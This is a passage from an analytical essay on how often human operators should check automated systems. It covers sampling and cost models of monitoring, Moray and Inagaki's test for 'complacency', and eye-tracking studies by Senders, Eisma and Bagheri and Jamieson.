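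Senders and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 1969. A pilot who controls an instrument tightly makes its pointer move less, so the dial he watches most closely can seem to need the least watching. They suggested that pilots flying by hand decide how often to look from how much the reading could move, rather than how much it is moving. For a person supervising an automatic system, they saw two possible strategies. She could look as often as if she were controlling the process by hand, so automation would reduce her manual work but not her visual work. Or she could simply monitor the dials, looking as often as their movement requires. They predicted that people would do something closer to the second.

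A more direct approach is to ignore the normal movement and calculate how often it is worth checking whether the system has failed. The two illustrations below do this, loosely following Sheridan's model. The numbers are invented, and the costs can be in any unit, such as dollars or minutes of work.

**Illustration A: the damage grows with time.** A check costs c. Failures arrive at random at a rate of r per hour, and each hour that a failure goes undetected costs L. If the operator checks every T hours, she pays c/T per hour for checking. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it goes undetected for T/2 hours on average, and failures cost rLT/2 per hour. The total is

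c/T + rLT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

T = √(2c/(rL))

With c = 1, a failure every 1,000 hours (r = 1/1000) and L = 8,000, the best interval is half an hour. Checking and failures then each cost 2 an hour. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval rises to five hours. The operator should then check a tenth as often, rather than a hundredth, because the best interval varies with the inverse square root of r.

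An ideal operator checks less often when she is busy, because the cost of a check includes whatever she could have done instead. If the phone is ringing and a check costs her four times as much, the best interval in the first case doubles from half an hour to an hour.

Costs are also not very sensitive to the choice of interval. If the operator in the first case checks every hour or every 15 minutes, instead of every half hour, her costs rise from 4 to 5 an hour. Someone who checks half as often as the benchmark is undersampling, but her costs are only 25 per cent above the ideal.

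**Illustration B: there is a deadline.** Now suppose that a failure costs K unless the operator catches it within D hours, and costs nothing if she does. If she checks every D hours, she catches every failure in time and pays c/D per hour. Checking more often gains her nothing. If she checks less often than that, she catches only the failures that begin in the last D hours before a check, which is a fraction D/T of them. Her cost per hour is then

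c/T + rK(1 − D/T) = rK + (c − rKD)/T

If rKD is greater than c, the cost rises as T gets longer, so she should go back to checking every D hours. If rKD is less than c, the cost falls as T gets longer, so the best policy is never to check.

Suppose the deadline is 15 minutes (D = 0.25), K = 1,000,000 and c = 1. If the system fails once in 1,000 hours, rKD is 250, and the operator should check every 15 minutes. That costs 4 an hour, while never checking would cost 1,000. If the system fails once in a million hours, rKD is 0.25. Checking every 15 minutes still costs 4 an hour, but never checking costs only 1, so the ideal operator never checks and misses every failure that occurs.

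Illustration B is much more sensitive to errors in the estimates than Illustration A. The optimal checking rate jumps at one failure in 250,000 hours, with no intermediate values. If K were 10,000,000, the operator of the very reliable system should check 96 times a day. Estimates of the loss from a rare disaster can easily differ by a factor of ten, and with estimates that far apart, one investigator would find the operator blameless while another would find her badly at fault.

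### What the models take as known

All these calculations assume that the ideal operator knows the relevant rates, which are W for each dial in Senders's model, the growth of P in Carbonell's, and r in the two illustrations. Moray argued that practised operators pick up such statistics unconsciously from long experience with the signals. That is plausible for a pointer that is always moving, but operators learn much less about rare failures from experience. Someone who has worked 1,000 hours without a failure cannot tell a system that fails once in 1,000 hours from one that fails once in 100,000, since the less reliable system has about a 37 per cent chance of running that long without failing. In Illustration A, the ideal intervals for those two systems are half an hour and five hours.

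The models also assume that an operator who checks a failed system always sees that it has failed. A glance at a moving gauge may well miss a fault. Suppose that in Illustration A each check has only an even chance of revealing the failure. The failure then goes undetected for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval falls from 30 minutes to about 17. An operator who checks every 30 minutes is therefore undersampling under this assumption, even though that interval is optimal when checks are perfect.

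Finally, most of the models treat the instruments, or the failures, as independent of each other. Baron and Kleinman thought this was perhaps the most significant limitation of the models they reviewed, which included Senders's. An aircraft's altimeter and rate-of-climb indicator carry much of the same information, so a pilot who has just read one has less need to read the other. Adding up the looking that each instrument would require on its own therefore overstates how much the whole panel requires.

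Assuming that failures are independent can make the calculated checking interval too long or too short. Suppose the system in Illustration A gets maintenance once every 1,000 hours, and half of its failures happen in the hour afterwards. The average is still one failure per 1,000 hours, the rate that gave the half-hour interval. But an ideal operator who knows the pattern checks about every 80 seconds during that hour and about every 42 minutes the rest of the time. By the half-hour benchmark, she would be undersampling for 999 of every 1,000 hours.

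## Moray and Inagaki's test for complacency

Moray and Inagaki published their critique in 2000, and Moray returned to it in a 2003 paper. Engineers had used the idea of an ideal operator to design panels and predict where pilots look. Moray and Inagaki used it to ask what a missed failure can prove about the operator. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A person can attend to only one source of information at a time, so each look at one display delays a look at the others.
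2. The best way of dividing these looks gives few of them to a source that rarely changes or rarely fails.
3. An operator who divides her looks in the best way will therefore be looking elsewhere when some failures happen, and will miss any that she needed to see before her next look.
4. Since even ideal operators miss failures, a miss does not show that an operator monitored badly.
5. To be complacent is to monitor less than one should.

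Under Moray and Inagaki's test, an operator is complacent only if she checked less often than a model of ideal checking prescribes. Anyone who calls her complacent has to state the model and show that she fell short of it.

Bagheri and Jamieson write in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* that complacency implies "under-sampling, not missed signals".

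The last premise is a definition, and someone who uses "complacent" to mean "smug" could reject it. Researchers who relied on the ASRS definition would find it harder to reject, because that definition requires an "unjustified" assumption that all is well, and an operator who checked as well as possible has all the justification that checking can give.

The premise that operators attend to one source at a time is a simplification, because people can notice a flashing light at the edge of their vision or hear an alarm while they read a gauge. Bagheri and Jamieson, who took this rule from earlier work by Moray and Inagaki, called it a "conservative practical approximation". The argument depends only on the weaker claim that time spent looking at one display cannot be spent looking at another.

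Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible. This supports Moray and Inagaki's point, but it concerns how long a person can keep watching, whereas the sampling models concern how many things she can watch at once. The ideal operator in those models never tires, so a benchmark that leaves out lapses of attention sets a standard no real person can meet over a long shift.

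### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical

Moray gave names to the three ways in which an operator's checking can compare with the benchmark. A complacent operator checks less often than the benchmark prescribes, and a sceptical operator checks more often. An operator who checks as often as it prescribes is eutactic, from the Greek for "well ordered". (Bagheri and Jamieson print the word as "eutectic", which is a metallurgist's term for a kind of alloy.)

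Suppose a warning light on the control-room operator's panel stays on for ten seconds and then goes out. She looks at it every 30 seconds, and a one-second look is always enough to see whether it is on. She will catch one warning in three, about the same rate as the constant-reliability group in the 1993 experiment.

Whether she looks often enough depends on her other work. If the second process and the phone take up 58 seconds of every minute, and all of that work matters more than the light, she has two seconds a minute left, enough for two looks. That is the most anyone could manage, so she is eutactic even though she misses two warnings out of three. If the other work takes only 40 seconds, she has time to look every ten seconds and catch every warning. Looking every 30 seconds is then undersampling, and she is complacent, although she misses the same share of warnings as before.

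| Time between looks | Warnings caught | With 58 seconds of other work a minute | With 40 seconds of other work a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 17% | Complacent | Complacent |
| 30 seconds | 33% | Eutactic | Complacent |
| 10 seconds | 100% | Sceptical | Eutactic |
| 5 seconds | 100% | Sceptical | Sceptical |

A detection rate, whether 33 or 100 per cent, therefore cannot show how well an operator monitors unless we also know her other duties. Judged by misses alone, the busy operator who looks every ten seconds would seem an excellent monitor. But she spends six seconds a minute on the light when she has only two to spare, so she takes four seconds from more important work. Moray calls such an operator "sceptical", by which he means that she misallocates her effort.

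An operator can also look at one display too rarely because she looks at another too often. By Bagheri and Jamieson's own benchmark, their participants looked at the tracking window too rarely and at the fuel window too often.

A miss can still be evidence of poor monitoring, but its strength depends on how often an ideal checker would miss a warning. Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that the busy operator looks every 30 seconds, as she should, or every 60. She would miss a given warning two times in three at the shorter interval and five times in six at the longer one. One miss should therefore raise the supervisor's estimate that she looks too seldom only from 50 to 56 per cent. The operator with 40 seconds of other work would miss nothing if she checked ideally, so if she misses even one warning, she either looked too seldom or saw the light and failed to take it in.

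An ideal operator will therefore miss some failures only in some jobs, where she has too little time for everything or where the time and effort of checking outweigh the harm from the failures it would catch. If she has time to spare and checks take little effort, an ideal operator may catch every failure, and the limits of attention do not excuse an operator who misses one.

### Blame and design

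The warning light also illustrates Moray and Inagaki's complaint that the word "complacency" blames operators for what may be poor design. If a designer made the light stay on until the operator pressed a button, the busy operator would catch every warning within 30 seconds without changing her behaviour. Telling her to be more vigilant would only take time from her more important work.

Inagaki and Furukawa (2004), in *Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control*, later studied a case in which the system's design made a very large difference. They modelled drivers using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The system could handle gentle braking by that car, but at the end of each simulated trip the car braked hard. Drivers started out vigilant. They became one step less attentive after every ten uneventful episodes in a row, and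 one step more attentive after an alarming episode. Drivers who reached the lowest step stayed there and did not respond to anything.

Inagaki and Furukawa compared three designs, running 5,000 trips for each combination of conditions. The figures below are for trips of 100 episodes, with a 50-metre gap between the cars and an alarm in one of every ten episodes.

| What the system did when the car ahead braked hard | Drivers in the lowest state at the alert | Collisions |
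|---|---|---|
| Sounded an alert and left emergency braking to the driver | 25% | 1,478 |
| Sounded an alert, then braked hard if the driver did not respond within two seconds | 24% | 1,280 |
| Sounded an alert and braked hard at the same moment | 26% | 0 |

The drivers were about equally inattentive under all three designs, but the share of trips with a collision ranged from nearly a third to zero. An investigator who saw only the crashes under the first design might well have blamed the drivers, and could not have known that the third design would have prevented all of them.

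Inagaki and Furukawa chose the rules for how drivers lose attention and how fast they respond, so the simulation illustrates a possibility and does not measure real drivers. The design with the two-second delay produced 1,280 collisions when the simulated drivers became less attentive after ten uneventful episodes, and 4 when they did so after 20.

Four years after Inagaki and Moray set conditions for using the word "complacent", Inagaki and Furukawa's 2004 paper uses it throughout to mean trusting a machine excessively. Inagaki and Furukawa did not calculate how often a driver should look at the road. This is less inconsistent than it appears, because they put the inattention into the model themselves and did not infer it from the crashes. But it does show how easily even someone who had argued for a benchmark can use the word without one.

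Proof of undersampling would not settle who is to blame. In the task battery, a person who checks the gauges equally often at both levels of reliability finds a fault much less often when the software is more reliable. Drawing on 1963 work by Jerison and Wing, Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that finding a fault reinforces the habit of looking. If so, operators of a very reliable system could learn to look too seldom, and "complacent" would describe their checking accurately but explain it poorly.

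### Whether anyone can calculate the benchmark

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accept that researchers should judge monitoring separately from its outcome. They doubt that Moray and Inagaki's way of judging it is practical, partly because bandwidth is hard to work out for real systems. Senders chose the bandwidth of each dial in his experiments. In a refinery, hundreds of readings depend on one another and change their behaviour when the plant starts up, shuts down or switches products. The operator's adjustments also alter them. An investigator would have to reconstruct all this for the hours before an accident.

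One reply is that whoever accuses an operator of complacency must establish how often she should have looked. If nobody can work that out, nobody can say that she looked too seldom, and the failures she missed cannot be used as the standard instead.

Parasuraman and Manzey could answer that their definition also allows "some standard", such as a written procedure or another group's performance. But falling short of another group's performance does not necessarily make an operator complacent, since that group may itself be sceptical.

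A rough benchmark is often enough to show that an operator undersampled. If every defensible set of assumptions puts the best checking interval between two and ten minutes, an operator who is recorded as not looking for 40 minutes undersampled. But when the best interval is uncertain by a factor of two, an investigator cannot sort operators who are that close to it into complacent and eutactic. If damage grows with time, the distinction matters little, because expected losses change slowly around the best interval.

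Researchers can also build a benchmark from measurements when they cannot derive one. Bagheri and Jamieson did this for the task battery without using bandwidth. They treated the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel task as three windows, and assumed that a beginner needs one second per look, which gives 60 looks a minute to divide among them. For each window they defined a penalty that runs from 1, if the person never looks, to 0, if she looks constantly. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of the software's failures that she misses. For the other tasks, it is the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel level is outside its limits.

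To find out how the costs fall as people look more often, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one window at a time in step with a metronome, and recorded how badly they did at each speed. Five people did this for tracking and three for fuel. Bagheri and Jamieson fitted a curve to each set of results, added the three costs together, and searched for the division of looks that made the total smallest. This was a look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at tracking every 1.5 seconds and at fuel every 8.5 seconds.

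A person who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds has at least two chances to see a ten-second fault. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that people could do almost perfectly on all three tasks at once. An ideal operator would therefore miss very little in this task, and a person who catches a third of the failures is far from ideal. Moray and Inagaki were right that Parasuraman's group had not supplied a benchmark in 1993, but a benchmark for the same battery makes it harder to use Moray and Inagaki's argument to explain the misses as the unavoidable result of divided attention.

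Two things weaken that conclusion. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that the three tasks were equally important, but the original researchers had told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel. If the gauges mattered less, the best number of looks at them would be lower, although one look every ten seconds would still have been enough to see every fault, using only a tenth of the looks available. Bagheri and Jamieson also warned that real people could not reach their optimum, because it assumes that they never look away from the screen and participants had to look down at the keyboard. They proposed it as a reference for comparing strategies. A participant who falls slightly short of it may be doing as well as a person can, so it would be a mistake to call her complacent.

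They acknowledged other weaknesses, including that the curves came from a small number of people and that they assumed people look at regular intervals. A real operator would look at the fuel more often as the level neared its limit, as Carbonell's model predicts. Parasuraman and Manzey's doubt about real control rooms is reasonable, given that even a small laboratory task with three windows needs this much work and this many assumptions.

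### Costs and sudden failures

Parasuraman and Manzey also object that the sampling theorem does not account for the consequences of neglecting a variable. Under the theorem, an operator should check cabin temperature and altitude equally often if they vary equally fast, although neglecting altitude can kill everyone on board.

They are right about the theorem, but Moray and Inagaki's argument requires only some normative model, and Carbonell's and Sheridan's models include costs.

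A model with costs is essential for sudden, rare failures. Under the sampling theorem, the operator should look every half hour while the tank controller works. But a sensor reading that jumps instantly from normal to dangerous is a sum of swings at every frequency, so it has no finite bandwidth, and no finite rate of looking is enough to reconstruct it. The operator should therefore look almost never if the theorem is applied to the quiet period, or without pause if it is applied to the jump, and neither result is useful to her. A cost model like those in the earlier illustrations avoids the problem because it does not use bandwidth.

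The method of counting costs therefore affects the benchmark. Bagheri and Jamieson's optimal interval between looks at the gauges was about 4.3 seconds whether the software corrected 56 per cent of the faults or 87.5 per cent. This seems to contradict the premise that a source that rarely fails needs only a few looks.

This is because they counted the share of failures missed, so missing both failures in a high-reliability block counted as much as missing all seven in a low-reliability one. To catch a given share of unpredictable failures, a person has to look equally often no matter how few there are. If each missed failure counted equally instead, a person with seven failures to catch would have three and a half times as much to lose as a person with two, and should look at least as often.

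It can be sensible to judge operators either by the share of failures they catch or by the total losses. A hospital might require its staff to catch 95 per cent of a monitor's failures, while a factory might care only about the total cost of spoiled goods. If an operator says she rarely looked because the system rarely failed, that is a good defence in the factory but a poor one in the hospital.

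### What the operator could have known

The benchmark also depends on how often the system fails, which the operator usually doesn't know. Suppose she has supervised it for 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and has never seen a failure. If it failed once in 1,000 hours on average, she would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that time. She can therefore conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about one failure in 1,000 hours, but not how far below.

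This matters a great deal in the earlier illustration where damage grows with time, since a check costs 1 and each hour of undetected failure costs 8,000.

| Assumed failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | The highest rate that fits her record at 95 per cent confidence | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 3,000 hours | The average she should expect if she thought all rates equally likely before she began | 52 minutes |
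| 1 in 100,000 hours | A figure in the manufacturer's manual | 5 hours |

If she checks once an hour, she is undersampling by the 30-minute and 52-minute benchmarks and sceptical by the five-hour one.

Now suppose the manual is wrong and the true rate is one failure in 1,000 hours. She trusts the manual and checks every five hours, which is a tenth as often as she should at the true rate. The total cost of checks and failures is about five times the lowest possible. But an ideal operator with the same information would have checked just as often, so calling her complacent would blame her for the manufacturer's mistake.

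Designers still need a benchmark that uses the true failure rate, to decide how often operators should check and to see how much harm bad information causes. An investigator judging the operator herself should use what she knew or could reasonably have found out. Including what she could have found out keeps the standard from becoming too lenient. If reports of failures at other plants were on her desk, her own 3,000 hours without a failure are not much of an excuse.

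Moray and Inagaki's argument is compatible with this restriction, but the restriction makes their test harder to apply because an investigator has to establish both how often the operator looked and what she had been told about the system's reliability.

### Whose costs count

The person who does the checking seldom bears most of the consequences of a disaster. According to Aerossurance, Innes-Jones concluded from past research that an operator weighs the lower workload from monitoring less against the perceived risk of an automation failure. Innes-Jones added that experience can lower the perceived risk, because people learn how far they can push a system. This is much the same trade-off as in Sheridan's model, but it uses the operator's own benefit and perceived risk.

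The benchmark can change a great deal if it is calculated from the operator's own quantities. Suppose again that the system fails once in 1,000 hours, and that an hour of undetected failure costs the public 8,000 but costs the operator only 80, because all she faces is an unpleasant interview with her manager. The best interval between checks is half an hour by the public's costs and five hours by hers. If she checks every five hours, she is eutactic by her own standard but complacent by the public's.

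A benchmark based on what the operator has at stake would also excuse too much. A pilot who cared nothing for his passengers could be eutactic while hardly looking at his instruments, because he had little at stake. Most people would still call him complacent. The benchmark has to be based on the harms that the operator has a duty to protect people from, and identifying those harms requires a moral or legal judgement.

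Employers and regulators make some of these judgements when they write procedures, but they don't always agree with each other or with the public. The owner of a chemical plant may consider the damage a failure would do to its equipment, while people living next to the plant consider the danger to their lives. When a failure has a deadline, as in the second of the earlier illustrations, the choice between such judgements can determine whether the ideal operator checks many times a day or never.

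Two investigators with different values can apply the test to the same operator and reach opposite verdicts. Critics could see this as a reason to abandon it, but every use of "complacent" involves a view of how much care the operator owed to whom. Investigators who have to write down a benchmark must also write down the value judgments behind it, which lets other people dispute them.

### The burden of proof

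Moray and Inagaki's argument succeeds in placing the burden of proof on anyone who calls an operator complacent. The investigator needs a record or a good estimate of how often the operator looked, a benchmark to compare it with, and a defense of the failure rate and costs on which the benchmark depends. A missed failure supplies none of these, although it can strengthen the case when the benchmark shows that an ideal operator would probably have caught it.

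The argument does not show that operators monitor well. Its premises describe an ideal operator, and the fact that she would miss some failures doesn't tell us whether real operators resemble her. Complacency could be common in cockpits and control rooms even if no one had proved a case of it. Anyone who defends an operator by calling her eutactic needs a benchmark and evidence of where she looked, just as her accuser does.

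## How closely people match an ideal sampler

The idea that a real operator is eutactic is more plausible if trained people already divide their looks roughly as the models prescribe. Researchers have tested this mostly with moving dials, beginning with Senders, who filmed people's eyes while they watched a panel.

### Senders's observers

In Senders's first experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day for 30 days, and Senders analysed three minutes of film from each hour. The number of looks per second at a dial, its glance rate, rose with the dial's bandwidth W in almost a straight line, which Eisma and colleagues give as

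glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44W

The sampling theorem prescribes at least 2W, so these students looked at every dial somewhat more often than they needed to.

Senders then ran four similar experiments with six dials and five high school students, who had at least ten hours of training. The line was just as straight but much flatter:

glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61W

The table compares this line with two benchmarks. The stricter is 2W, and the other is W, which applies to an observer who can also read a pointer's speed.

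| Bandwidth (hertz) | Looks per second, from the fitted line | Benchmark 2W | Benchmark W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

By the 2W benchmark, the students looked at the fastest dial half as often as they should have and at the slowest more than three times as often as they should have. By the W benchmark, they looked at the fastest dial almost exactly as often as they should have and at all the others too often. So whether they undersampled any dial depends on whether they could read a dial's speed as well as its position.

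The correlation between bandwidth and glance rate was 0.98 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the later ones. Glance rate therefore rose almost linearly with bandwidth, but the correlations would be just as high if the slope were half the slope for an ideal sampler.

The two panels also had the same total bandwidth, 1.2 hertz, so on Senders's theory each needed 2.4 looks a second. According to the fitted lines, the four-dial group made about 3.1 looks a second and the six-dial group about 1.8. Senders suggested that the two slowest dials put an extra load on memory and drew attention away from the fast ones. Reading speed can't be the whole explanation, because presumably both groups could read the dials fast enough.

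### What draws the eye

Eisma and colleagues were the first to properly repeat the six-dial study, in 2018, with 86 university students. Their eye tracker took 2,000 readings a second, while Senders's camera took 12 frames a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials and pressed the spacebar when a pointer crossed its threshold. The glance rates correlated at 0.99 with Senders's. The slope of the line was 0.61 for the first video a student saw and 0.68 for the last.

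Senders insisted that his theory applied only to skilled observers, yet these students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial. If novices produce the same line as people with ten hours of training, the line is poor evidence that the trained people had learned the bandwidths. This experiment therefore doesn't support Moray's view that practised operators learn such statistics, though that view may still be right.

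The students matched Senders's line but were still not good at the task. They pressed the spacebar within half a second of a crossing for 48 per cent of crossings in their first video and 51 per cent in their last. For the slowest dial, which they greatly oversampled by either benchmark, the figure was 31 per cent. The scoring was crude. Crossings came about once a second, so some presses probably counted for the wrong dial, and it is hard to judge when a slow pointer crosses a line. Even so, people can look at a source more often than necessary and still respond badly to what happens on it.

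How closely the same students matched the 2W benchmark depended heavily on the layout of the panel. With the fastest dials in the middle, which required the least eye movement, the slope was 1.00. With the fast dials in the corners, which required the most, it was 0.44, and the students looked at the slowest dial twice as often as they did in the easiest layout. However, the lowest slope, 0.38, came from a layout of intermediate difficulty, perhaps because each video also had its own pointer movements.

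Eisma and colleagues could also compare each look with what the pointer was doing at that moment, which Senders could not. The students did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, whether approaching the threshold or leaving it. When a normally slow pointer moved quickly, it got about as much attention as the fast dials.

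This is sensible, and it resembles Elkind's rule of looking again sooner when a reading is near its limit. It also means that an average interval between looks can mislead an investigator. An operator who looks every 30 seconds on average, but mostly when a reading is close to its limit, may monitor better than one who looks exactly every 15 seconds.

However, Elkind's observer relies on her last reading, whereas the students seem to have noticed the dials moving in their peripheral vision. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this by showing 33 students shortened versions of the same videos. In half the trials, the students could see only a circle slightly larger than one dial, which followed their gaze, and the rest of the screen was grey. Without peripheral vision, they did not spread their attention effectively across the dials. They had only a few minutes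 to learn which dials were fast, so people with weeks of practice might do better. But much of the agreement between novices and the sampling theorem seems to arise because the dials' movement attracts the eye roughly in proportion to their bandwidth.

### Pilots and the queueing model

Carbonell's queueing model, in which a pilot looks at whichever instrument is riskiest to neglect, did better than the sampling theorem when Senders and colleagues tested both on three pilots in a flight simulator. The seven runs covered the start of a descent, a full turn and a landing approach. For each run, the researchers fed the recorded instrument readings into the model, which chose an instrument every 0.4 seconds. After 240 choices, they compared its share of looks at each instrument with the pilot's. The average difference in each run was between 1 and 3.6 percentage points. The correlations were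 between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.19 to 0.94 for the sampling theorem.

Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers chose the inputs. The model needs five constants for every instrument, and each run produced only five or six percentages to compare with it. Many of the constants came from the recordings or the pilots' questionnaires, but the researchers adjusted others for each pilot and phase of flight. One pilot had revised his costs for the landing approach, but the new ones fitted badly, so the researchers went back to the ones he had erased. Another pilot had first marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable and then given it a cost, but he hardly ever looked at it, and a cost of zero fitted best.

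Senders and colleagues thought it was too early to use the model for design. The model also cannot show whether the pilots looked often enough, because it fixes the rate at one look every 0.4 seconds.

### SEEV: describing and prescribing

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues combined the influences on looking in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

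P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the tendency to look at an area A. S is salience, or how much the area stands out. EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is expectancy, or how often the viewer expects something to happen there, and it corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. V is the value of noticing what happens there. The lower-case letters are weights, and effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them.

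The model is good at predicting how people divide their looks among areas over a period of time, and researchers have applied it to pilots and drivers. It doesn't predict when the next look will come. The results of the 2018 dial experiment agree with it on bandwidth, effort and salience, though Eisma and colleagues did not fit the formula to their data. They also point out that salience and expectancy are hard to separate, because fast pointers are both more noticeable and more eventful. Value was the same for all their dials, but in earlier experiments by Michael Fleetwood, with five people in each, the length of people's looks changed with the points they could earn from a dial.

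How often people look at something is hard to interpret because several influences act together. Around 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Fitts's group had not recorded the instruments' readings, so nobody could check this.

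SEEV describes where people look and would be a poor benchmark in its current form. Suppose the control-room operator has two displays, one for the process she adjusts by hand and one for the automated tank. The scores below are invented, all the weights are 1, and she divides her looks between the displays in proportion to their total scores.

| | Manual process | Automated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 2 | 0 |
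| Effort | 1 | 2 |
| Expectancy | 3 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 3 |
| Total of all four terms | 5 | 2 |
| Expectancy plus value only | 4 | 4 |

With all four terms, the model predicts that she gives the tank 2 looks in 7, or 29 per cent. With only expectancy and value, it predicts half. An investigator who used the full model as a benchmark would find that her looks matched it exactly, because the model already includes the dull display and its awkward position.

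A benchmark should leave out salience, since an important reading is no less important for being hard to notice. Effort is harder to leave out, because moving the eyes a long way takes time, and in Sheridan's model that time counts against looking. An ideal operator would therefore look at a distant display a little less often, though real people probably cut back more than that. Whoever placed the display at the far end of the panel is responsible for at least some of the difference between real and ideal sampling.

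### Learning how often a system fails

Operators can follow a benchmark for supervising automation only if they know roughly how often the automation fails. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varies how long people use a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are, and examines the sensitivity and calibration of their reliability estimates. People are sensitive if they rate more reliable aids higher, and calibrated if their estimates are correct. Someone who rates a 70 per cent reliable aid at 50 per cent and a 90 per cent reliable aid at 70 per cent is sensitive but badly calibrated. Calibration matters more for setting a checking interval, because the calculation uses the failure rate itself.

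Researchers disagree about how accurately people judge the reliability of automation. In *Do I Trust a Machine?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that people using a simulated automated quality control system perceived its accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to match. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids. One explanation is that people expect automation to be perfect, so its errors make a disproportionate impression.

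Underestimating an aid's reliability would make people check too much, but this adds little to total costs when the aid fails often. An operator who believes that a 90 per cent reliable aid is only 80 per cent reliable expects twice as many failures as actually occur. If she follows the square-root rule in the earlier illustration, she checks about 1.4 times as often as is optimal, which raises her total costs by only 6 per cent.

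Changes in reliability are harder to learn, even for someone who counts perfectly. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, 60 participants used aids whose reliability fell by 0, 5 or 10 per cent. If an aid's reliability falls from 90 to 85 per cent, the expected number of errors in 100 trials rises from 10 to 15. An observer who records every error and reports a decline if she counts 15 or more will detect this decline about 54 per cent of the time, and will raise a false alarm about 7 per cent of the time when reliability hasn't changed. If reliability falls to 80 per cent, she will detect the decline 92 per cent of the time. A person who fails to notice a five-point loss in 100 trials may therefore be doing nearly as well as anyone could.

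Real operators don't see every error. In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable software corrected 14 of every 16 gauge malfunctions. If a person noticed only a third of those it missed, and nobody told her about the rest, she would see 14 successes and, on average, fewer than one failure in each block. She would put the software's reliability at about 95 per cent when it was really 87.5. She would then have reason to check less often, and so would miss more failures. She could be following the right rule for how often to check but applying it to an estimate that was wrong because her own checking had missed failures.

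The kind of error an aid makes also affects how people use it. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people used an aid for avoiding drone collisions. Equally noticeable misses and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts but changed how people depended on the aid in different ways. Researchers therefore can't predict how someone will use an aid from trust alone.

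### Moving dials and quiet automation

Senders's six-dial observers looked at the slowest dials several times as often as necessary, which Moray would call sceptical. This counts against the idea that people naturally neglect whatever changes slowly. Among the dial experiments' results, it is also the best support for Moray and Inagaki's suspicion that investigators use "complacent" too freely.

This is weak evidence about operators who supervise reliable automation, though. The six dials in the 2018 videos together crossed a threshold about once a second, whereas the control-room operator's system would fail about once in 1,000 hours at the rate used in the earlier illustrations. The dials also attracted attention by moving, but a tank temperature that takes four minutes to reach the alarm level probably climbs too slowly to catch the eye from across a panel.

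Senders's line is of little use here because it predicts frequent looks even at a dial that never moves. At zero bandwidth, the six-dial formula still gives 0.18 looks a second, or one every five or six seconds. Over an eight-hour shift, that would be more than 5,000 looks, and nobody monitors a storage tank that often.

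## Experiments that measure monitoring against a benchmark

Experiments with moving dials show little about how people supervise automation that seldom fails. To study that, researchers have to record how people check an automated system while it works and compare the record with a benchmark for the same task. Bagheri and Jamieson, at the University of Toronto, did this by tracking people's eyes during the task battery from the 1993 experiment. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin did it with a simulated life-support system in which people had to click on a reading to see it, so a computer log recorded what they checked.

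### Putting a price on looking

The Toronto benchmark combines the penalties described earlier for neglecting the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel. Bagheri and Jamieson set it out in a chapter of IFIP's *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, the proceedings of a 2004 conference. Let x, y and z be the looks per second that a person gives to the gauges, the tracking window and the fuel window. The benchmark is the set of values that makes this total as small as possible:

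cost = G(x) + T(y) + F(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1

G, T and F are the penalties for the three windows, each between 0 and 1. The limit on the right allows her at most one look a second.

Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that someone who hardly ever looks does about as badly as someone who never looks, and that someone who looks almost constantly does nearly perfectly. Each curve of performance against rate of looking is therefore flat at both ends and steep in the middle. To fit each curve, they measured performance at three rates of looking, drew the curve through the middle measurement, and used the other two to set its slope there. They accepted the curve only if it also passed within the scatter of the measurements at the lowest and highest rates.

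The solution gives the gauges 23.2 per cent of all looks when the software corrects 87.5 per cent of the malfunctions, and 22.8 per cent when it corrects 56.25 per cent. In a ten-minute block, that means about 139 looks to catch two failures with the better software, or about 70 per failure, and about 137 looks to catch seven with the worse software, or about 20 per failure. The formula's only penalty for a look that finds nothing is that the person could have looked at another window instead.

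The benchmark is also somewhat strict. Looking once every ten seconds can be enough to catch every fault, but Bagheri and Jamieson required each curve to keep falling until the person looks constantly, so their formula still gives a better score for looking more often. A person who looked at the gauges every eight seconds would be undersampling by their benchmark, but might still catch every fault.

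### Better looking without better detection

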